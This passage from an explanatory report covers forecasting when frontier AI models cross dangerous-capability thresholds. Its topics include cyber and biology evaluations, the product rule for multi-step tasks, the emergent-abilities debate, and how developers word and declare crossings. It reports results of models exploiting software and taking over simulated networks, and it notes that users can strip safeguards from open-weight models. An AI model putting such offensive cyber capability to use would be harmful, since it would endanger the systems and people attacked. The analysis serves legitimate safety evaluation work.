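The difference matters most for abilities that developers are not trying to improve. If there is one underlying ability, a model's capacity to help with weapons would rise with the index even if nobody trained it on anything related to weapons. If abilities are separate, a loading estimated from ordinary benchmarks partly reflects how much effort developers have put into the abilities those benchmarks test. The loading could be far too high for an ability they neglect and too low for one they suddenly start working on.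 Elections have no close equivalent, because a party's campaign can shift a target seat by a few points but can't replace the voters there.

Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for separate abilities, and sees developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. Even that evidence is ambiguous, since training on specialised data might improve other abilities too. A direct test would be to check whether scores follow the index on an unusual benchmark that developers had never trained their models for. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because they don't know what was in the training data.

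Cybersecurity shows how hard the two are to separate in practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are fine-tuning their open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to improve at cyber tasks. The model in the headline was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Z.ai as saying that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage that refines a model's skills and behaviour. Z.ai called the new cyber abilities "emergent", which suggests that they were a by-product of training the model to program, though they could also have come from deliberate training in hacking. If they were a by-product, GLM-5.3 is evidence that programming and hacking share an underlying ability, but not that biology shares it too.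 Either way, Z.ai made these gains in about two months without a new base model, so a forecaster can't assume that a residual measured in June will still be right in August.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented large residual is that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially released only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared the model with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

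The benchmarks mostly measured exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Much of the jump came from two newer tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, along with AISI's simulated networks and a set of past attacks on financial contracts. On older tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar because both were close to the maximum score. Some early comparisons also used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, which was in fact close to GPT-5.5. A forecaster who relied on those results would have badly misjudged the starting point.

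The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, as earlier models had been, and that it improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws were serious.

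The seven-month lead compares Mythos Preview with earlier cyber scores, not with its own general index, so it combines a surprise in general ability with one specific to hacking. Suppose the model was already as capable in April as Claude Fable 5 was in June, when Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the general index. The general trend stood at about 159.5 in early April, so Mythos Preview would have been 3 points, or about two and a half months, ahead. With a loading of 1, the remaining four and a half months would be the residual, but the actual split is unknown. The figures for GPT-5.5 also suggest that general ability accounts for only part of the surprise, since even the stronger Pro version was only 1.6 points, or about six weeks, above the general trend.

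Surprises in the general index can also be large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 2026, about 6 points above the line fitted to September's data. A jump in the index is a reason to expect every capability with a positive loading sooner, whereas a jump in hacking alone is a reason to change the forecast for hacking, and perhaps for closely related skills, but not for biology.

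Epoch AI chose to study Mythos Preview after Anthropic had claimed a leap in its abilities, so the model is not a typical case. The largest residual among dozens of models is a poor guide to the average residual. Still, developers need to prepare for the first model to cross a threshold, and that model is likely to have a large positive residual. Even the low end of the interval, three months, is about three times the typical distance between record-setting models and the general trend.

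### Open-weight models in cyber

Open-weight models provide a second comparison between general ability and hacking. Developers can't withdraw a model's weights once they've published them, and users can often remove the safeguards. After a closed model crosses a cyber threshold, defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

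These figures seem to show that open-weight models lag two or three months further behind in cyber than in general capability, but they come from different dates and methods.

| Source | Measure | Period | Open-weight model | Lag | What counts as catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months | Ahead in at least 5% of resampled fits |
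| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 6 months | A higher index |
| Barry | Cyber ECI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Scoring where closed leaders had stood |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Similar success rate |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Similar progress through the attack |

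The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better, even if the open-weight model is still behind. If the open-weight model must have a higher index than the closed one, the lag rises to six months. Barry's description of GLM-5.3 sounds closer to this stricter rule, and if that is how the cyber lag was measured, the difference in lag between the two domains almost disappears.

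Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one on the general index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is a lag of nearly seven months, the same as the top of the range for the cyber lag. The two lags therefore provide little evidence that open-weight models are unusually weak at hacking. A better comparison would measure both lags on the same day, with the same models and the same rule.

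The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the general lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026, based on Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis index. This is about half of October's cyber lag, but for a different model and index. AISI's cyber lag had itself fallen from between 6 and 10 months for models released in most of 2025. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests, so the general lag may be understated. The lag varies outside cyber as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

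Differences between cybersecurity tasks are clearer than the difference between cybersecurity and other fields. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. On AISI's tests, it matched models released four months earlier on short tasks and models released almost seven months earlier on long attacks. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks to test on than short tasks. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports uneven progress, with continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and a larger advance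 on multi-step attacks.

GLM-5.3's results were even more uneven. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model has to crash a program using a description of a known flaw. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. But GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 54.4% to 78.0%, and on ExploitGym, where it completed 130 tasks in six hours to Mythos 5's 247. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally good. If a threshold concerns building working exploits, averaging CyberGym with the other two tests would make GLM-5.3 look closer to it than it is.

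## Why success on a many-step task can appear suddenly

A model's ability can rise steadily with the index while its success rate on a particular task stays near zero and then climbs steeply. This is most likely when the task has many steps and all of them must go right. Many capability thresholds describe such tasks, in which a model has to carry out a complex project from start to finish.

### The product rule

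Suppose a task has n steps, a model completes each one with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of completing the first two is p × p, and its chance of completing all n is

P = p^n

Taking logarithms gives ln P = n × ln p, so a small relative change in p produces a relative change in P about n times as large. With 32 steps, raising p by 1% of its value raises P by about 37%, rather than 32%, because the gains compound.

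The table applies the rule to an invented task with 32 steps. The middle column shows how far the model gets on average before its first failure.

| Reliability at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

If a task has 32 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 90% adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 95% to 98% adds 33. Around 97%, each extra point of reliability adds about 12 points. A forecaster who expects 97% reliability would therefore predict a 38% chance of finishing, but the actual chance would be 27% if reliability turned out to be 96%, or 52% if it turned out to be 98%.

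A real 32-step test followed a similar course. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models did at attacking a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 14 hours. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best run reached step 22, so a count of finished attempts would have stayed at zero for those eighteen months. By May 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

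If all the steps were equally hard, these results would mean that GPT-4o completes each step about 63% of the time, Opus 4.6 about 91% and Mythos Preview about 98%. The first 28-point improvement raised the chance of finishing the whole task from almost zero to 5%, and the next 7 points raised it to 60%. Part of the later jump probably came from letting the models use more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The averages of 1.7 and 9.8 are for runs limited to 10 million tokens, while AISI's later runs used up to 100 million.

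### How long the rise takes

The rise looks less abrupt when plotted against time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the product rule to show that the longest task a model can complete half the time is ln 0.5/ln p steps, where p is its reliability per step. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the failure rate doubles the length.

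If five index points still corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, and the product rule were exact, every five-point rise in the index would raise the chance of success from P to the square root of P. A chance of 0.4% would become 6%, then 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. At 14 points a year, each stage would take a little over four months. The number of steps would affect when the rise began but not how long it lasted, since a task twice as long would go through the same stages about four months later. Testers could miss the early part of the rise. If they made ten attempts when the true chance was 6%, they would be slightly more likely than not to see no successes, even though the chance would reach 50% in less than nine months.

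Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted this pattern fairly well. Models seemed to have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so doubling a task's length squared the chance of success. Ord has since changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which fitted

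P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A constant failure rate means that k is 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI models were around 0.6, which suggests that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. It also makes the rise gentler. Over the same 20 index points, the chance of success would go from 20% to 74% instead of from 6% to 84%.

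But a curve fitted across many tasks can be flatter than the curve for any one of them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the fitted k can be below 1 even if the failure rate is constant within every task, as long as some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Repeated attempts at the same task help to distinguish a falling failure rate from differences in difficulty. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases a model's attempts at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Zhao's reanalysis found evidence against a falling failure rate for five leading models in one release of METR's data. In a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and both results need assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Still, if a model succeeds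 nearly always or nearly never on most tasks, it may cross a threshold tied to one task faster than METR's averaged curve suggests.

### Retries, alternative routes and hard steps

Real tasks often allow retries. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing each step and, if it fails, can retry once with the same chance of success. Its chance of completing each step rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 0.08% to 27%. With retries, the steep rise in task success therefore occurs at a lower success rate per attempt.

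A retry only helps if the model notices its mistake and tries something else. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR read failed attempts by older and newer models and found that the newer ones were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. A model that learns to recover can become far more likely to finish a task even if its first-try success rate on each step stays the same. Retries also use time and money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

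Alternative routes have a similar effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula for the chance that at least one of two independent routes through a stage works, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the routes' probabilities of success. If each route works 60% of the time, there is an 84% chance that at least one does.

Steps are rarely independent, but the product rule still holds exactly if each probability is the chance of completing a step given that the model has completed all the earlier ones. A forecaster who instead tests the steps separately and multiplies the averages can get the wrong answer. Suppose a model's per-step reliability is 99% on half its attempts and 91% on the other half, perhaps because it sometimes misunderstands the problem at the start. The average is 95%, for which the simple rule predicts a 19% chance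 of completing 32 steps, but the true chance is 39%. If the model then makes 60% fewer errors on both kinds of attempt, its true chance rises to 59%, while the simple rule predicts a larger rise, from 19% to 52%.

Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Almost all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Reasoning models did not have this problem. The effect of earlier errors makes no difference on a task where a single error means failure, but it makes recovery harder on a task that allows it.

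One very hard step can keep the chance of finishing a task low, because that chance is the product of the success rates on every step. Suppose a model completes each of 31 steps 99% of the time and the remaining step only 2% of the time. Its average reliability is 96%, but its chance of finishing is 1.5%. Perfecting all 31 easy steps would raise that chance to only 2%, whereas getting the hard step right half the time, or finding a way around it that works half the time, would raise it to 37%.

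The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. AISI's second simulated system had only seven steps, but the most recent models in its first set of results completed an average of between 1.2 and 1.4 steps. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed all seven in 3 of 10 attempts.

The software around a model also affects how well it handles long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of code for simulated 3D worlds, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of tasks fell to about a fifth of its short-task level when the tasks had 13 steps. The score fell much less when the same model ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool.

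### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden gains well before models could attempt tasks this long. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also warned that marking a long answer only as right or wrong could hide steady improvement. On six of their tasks, larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability even while scores stayed flat.

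*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) tested that warning. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, its chance of getting all L digits right is about p^L, by the same product rule. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the original scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities previously reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. The paper concludes that some reported cases were products of the scoring, but it does not claim that models can never gain an ability suddenly.

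Later work found jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two continuous measures on multiple-choice exams, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Like plain accuracy, both improved only after the model's training error had fallen below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where the jump remains under a different metric. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the statistic's cutoff for emergence, though most people would call that a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in small models,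 which would be unlikely if scoring were the only cause.

Chance differences between training runs may also explain sudden jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The proportion in the successful group grew gradually with size. Someone who trained one model at each size would see a sudden jump wherever a run happened to land in the successful group. The two groups remained when the researchers measured error on a continuous scale. A similar split appeared when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on exam questions.

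How tasks were scored probably explains much of the 2022 evidence for sudden jumps, but not all of it. The experiments on repeated training used small models, because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. If leading models' abilities also vary from one training run to the next, even a perfect forecast of a model's size and training budget would give only a probability that it has a particular ability.

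### When all-or-nothing is the right measure

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument helps forecasters choose what to measure. Step reliability or partial progress will improve long before a model completes the whole task. But measuring them doesn't make the threshold itself any smoother. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering a task. In arithmetic, an answer with one wrong digit arguably deserves partial credit. But if a policy depends on whether a model can complete a dangerous project on its own, completion is what matters, and a smoother score would measure something else.

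Partial success matters more when a threshold concerns how much a model helps people. If a model fails at one step, a person who can do that step unaided may still complete the task with the model's help, so their combined chance of success can be high even when the model's chance alone is near zero.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that warning signs may not always come in time, because a dangerous ability could appear along with them or too soon afterward for developers to react. It also shows that performance can jump without a new model. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of one type of software-security task in the original test, but on 71% when other researchers gave it better tools, and on all of them with several attempts. In the product model, rising step reliability would warn testers unless a hard step came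 early. If a model always fails at step 10, testers learn nothing about its ability at steps 11 to 32 unless they also start it from a later step.

### Averages and single tasks

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that performance was "predictable at a general level" but could change abruptly on a specific task. The average across tasks can still rise smoothly because different tasks jump at different times.

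Recent forecasts of average scores have sometimes been very accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted separate curves to 17 tasks, combined them, and predicted an average score of 0.384 for a larger model that scored 0.387. Errors on individual tasks can cancel in an average, so this close match is weak evidence that each curve was right.

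Single benchmarks are less consistent. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was at least 15% for 14 of the 49 benchmarks. This was easier than forecasting the scores of future models, which have no other scores to predict from.

Performance on a single task can depart far from the average. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, while the two newer models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra scored only about five points higher than Sol on the ECI, and under the square-root rule even a ten-point rise would increase a model's success rate from 6% to 50% at most. The difference in ECI alone therefore can't explain the change from no successes to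 no failures. More likely, the newer models had got past one or two very hard steps, or had improved at hacking faster than at everything else.

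## How thresholds are worded and how a crossing is declared

A test on a simulated network has a clear result, because the model either takes over the network or fails. But a capability threshold is a sentence in a company policy, and someone at the company has to decide whether a set of test results meets it. Two companies can therefore reach different findings about equally capable models, and one company can change its finding even if the model hasn't changed.

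### Definitions in three frameworks

The table summarises the thresholds of three developers. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Google DeepMind's come from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. Anterola and colleagues used that version of the framework to compare the three companies' cyber thresholds in July 2026.

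| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
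| Cyber | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI makes progress substantially faster than historical rates |

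OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August because the existing document, written mostly in 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied one of the existing thresholds to its Astra model. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which describes a framework for safety cases as work in progress. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed.

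Anthropic's lower biology threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both concern people with basic technical training, but only OpenAI specifies a baseline, requiring the model's help to be meaningful compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. An experiment in 2026 might compare people using the model with people using the present-day internet, including any AI tools the organisers don't block. If those tools make the internet group better at the task, the experiment will understate the model's help as OpenAI defines it.

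For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do work that would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19.

OpenAI's Critical definitions all contain an "or", so a model crosses the threshold as soon as it meets one of the conditions. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of meeting each of two conditions by a certain date. The chance of a crossing is 36% if the conditions are independent, but stays near 20% if the same advance would satisfy both. A forecaster who considers only the more familiar condition will tend to predict too late a date.

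Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Expected harm also depends on attackers and defenders, so it could rise or fall while the model stays the same.

For AI research, Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires roughly a fivefold increase sustained for several months. If AI made both companies progress three times as fast as in 2024, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would not have reached Critical on speed alone.

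### From test results to a finding

OpenAI begins with automated tests cheap enough to run on every model it assesses, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It then looks for stronger evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model and more expensive studies by outside organisations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and the planned safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model, though they can reject its advice.

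The automated tests are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at showing that it has reached one. Many of them measure something easier than the threshold itself, such as answering written questions about laboratory problems. A model that fails such a test is almost certainly below the threshold, provided that it performed as well as it could and had good tools, but a model that passes may still be unable to do the harder task.

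Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. Testers give it an exam that 95% of models with that ability would pass, along with 50% of models without it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 32%. As models improve in general, more of those without the dangerous ability will pass too. Once 95% of them do, the chance stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails.

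A developer can run out of tests that show a model is below a threshold before having any that could show the model has crossed it. In biology, nobody can safely run the most direct test, in which novices try to make a real weapon.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that the reports would not depend entirely on whether it found that a model had crossed the threshold.

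Expert judgement also matters in biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the underlying model had reached the lower biology threshold but not the higher one. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it reached the same conclusion, partly because that model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A forecaster can extrapolate a score, but it is much harder to predict when the last disqualifying weakness will disappear. Anthropic's policy does not specify the deciding tests, because the company does not think it can yet do so in much detail.

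### An uplift of 1.97 against a line of 2

A human uplift trial measures a model's help more directly. Researchers let one group of people use the model, limit another group to ordinary resources such as the internet, and score the plans each group produces. The uplift is the first group's average score divided by the second's. In Anthropic's biology trials, the uplift was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the 2 the company treated as a warning signal. Claude Opus 4.6's result was slightly weaker than Opus 4.5's. All three models already had the safeguards for Anthropic's lower biology threshold, so the results mattered mainly for the higher one.

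These trials tend to be small, because they need suitable volunteers for many hours and experts to mark the plans. Suppose each group has ten people. Those without the model average 30 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 12, and those with it average 59, with a standard deviation of 15. The figures are invented, but they give an uplift of 1.97. The relative standard error of that ratio is approximately

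√[((12/30)² + (15/59)²)/10] = 0.15

or 15%. The 95% interval for the true uplift then runs from about 1.5 to 2.6. Without any other information, a forecaster should put the chance that the true uplift is above 2 at 46%. For a measured uplift of 1.82 with the same relative error, the chance would be 26%. To be 95% sure that an uplift measured at 1.97 was really below 2, the researchers would need about 2,700 people in each group.

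The order of the results is also weak evidence of a trend. With groups of ten, a new model whose true uplift was 10% higher than its predecessor's would still get a lower result about a third of the time. True uplift could therefore have risen steadily despite the dip for Opus 4.6, and the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 could be due to chance.

When a result is this close to the threshold, whether the company declares a crossing depends more on its rule for interpreting the result than on the result itself. The table compares three possible rules, again with a 15% error. A cautious company declares a crossing unless the trial rules out an uplift of 2 with 95% confidence, which means any measured uplift above 1.56 counts. A literal company declares a crossing when the measured uplift reaches 2. A strict company waits for 95% confidence that the true uplift is above 2, which requires a measured uplift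 of 2.56.

| True uplift | Chance that the cautious company declares | Chance that the literal company declares | Chance that the strict company declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 3% | 0% |
| 1.8 | 83% | 24% | 1% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 93% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The cautious company would have declared a crossing at both 1.82 and 1.97, and the other two companies at neither. If the true uplift rose by 0.5 a year (also an invented figure), the cautious company would typically declare a crossing about two years before the strict one, even if their models were identical. An error of that size would be much larger than most errors in forecasting the index.

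### Crossings declared in 2025 and 2026

The main declarations so far are based on different kinds of finding.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, lower biology | Provisional: could not rule it out |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI, High in biology | Precautionary: no definitive evidence |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, High in cyber | Classified as High |
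| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, no cyber threshold | None |
| August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Reached |
| November 2026 | No single model | Anthropic, AI research | Reached, based on expected progress |

Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025, a model could keep the existing safeguards only if Anthropic could show that its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4 in biology, so it applied the stronger safeguards provisionally, without concluding that the model needed them. Three months later, OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5, treating it as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither decision is good evidence of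 when models gained the ability.

Astra is the clearest case of a company moving from one kind of finding to the other. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed the model had reached Critical, the first to do so. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) appeared on 8 August, and its headline treated the crossing as established, although its summary said only that OpenAI could not rule it out. Because OpenAI's two findings came 26 days apart, a forecasting question such as "Will OpenAI have a Critical model by the end of August?" could have been settled either way.

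In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so its framework required the matching safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview was stronger at hacking but crossed no formal cyber threshold because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had none. Anterola and colleagues trace this gap to version 2.2 of the policy, in which Anthropic listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but had not decided on a threshold or the safeguards it would require. Version 3.0 dropped the cyberattack category in February 2026.

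Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview despite having no formal cyber threshold, and it still tests its models for hacking ability. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the cyber results separately from the tests covered by the Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes extra safeguards on the version for general use. A forecaster who used formal crossings to track cyber ability would have recorded GPT-5.5 and missed the more capable Mythos Preview. Someone who correctly predicted Mythos Preview's abilities would still have been wrong to predict that Anthropic would declare a cyber crossing.

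Anthropic's November declaration on AI research went further than the others because it relied on a forecast. Zinner traces how the wording changed across three versions of the company's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The 10 November filing declared the threshold met, but doesn't specify which future models the company expects, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

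Outsiders could check the evidence on past progress a little better. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The match with the biology result is a coincidence. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR (2026) also considered whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers, and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

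### For and against declaring early

The main reason to declare early is that late safeguards can do far more harm than early ones. A company that waits until a crossing is almost certain will probably add safeguards too late.

Tests can also miss abilities that later emerge in use. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may find better tools or ways of prompting it after release. The distance to a threshold is also hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning before larger models became dangerous. In its review of the policy's first year, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. A developer that can't tell how near a model is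 to a threshold can reasonably prepare early instead.

An early declaration may partly reflect the developer's own caution. Two companies with the same model and evidence could declare a crossing months apart because one tolerates more risk. Commercial pressure could also lead a company to delay a finding that would hold up a release, or to declare early to look responsible or technically advanced. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. They conclude that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do.

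Early declarations also leave open whether the model needed the safeguards, because a developer that already has them in place has less reason to pay for a large trial to find out. Safeguards are also an unreliable sign of a crossing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with expanded biological protections even though it judged that the model had not reached the higher biology threshold.

A forecaster does best to treat the arrival date of a dangerous ability as a range. The range starts when the developer last ruled the threshold out convincingly and ends when someone first shows that a model has crossed it. A precautionary declaration usually falls within this range. Treating the declaration as the exact date of a crossing would make dangerous abilities seem to arrive earlier than they did, and a forecast fitted to such dates would reflect developers' caution as well as models' progress.

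Precaution still seems the better policy for safety. It makes forecasting harder, but the difficulty is manageable if the developer publishes the reason for each declaration, as OpenAI did by separating its August and September findings on Astra.

### When the definition changes

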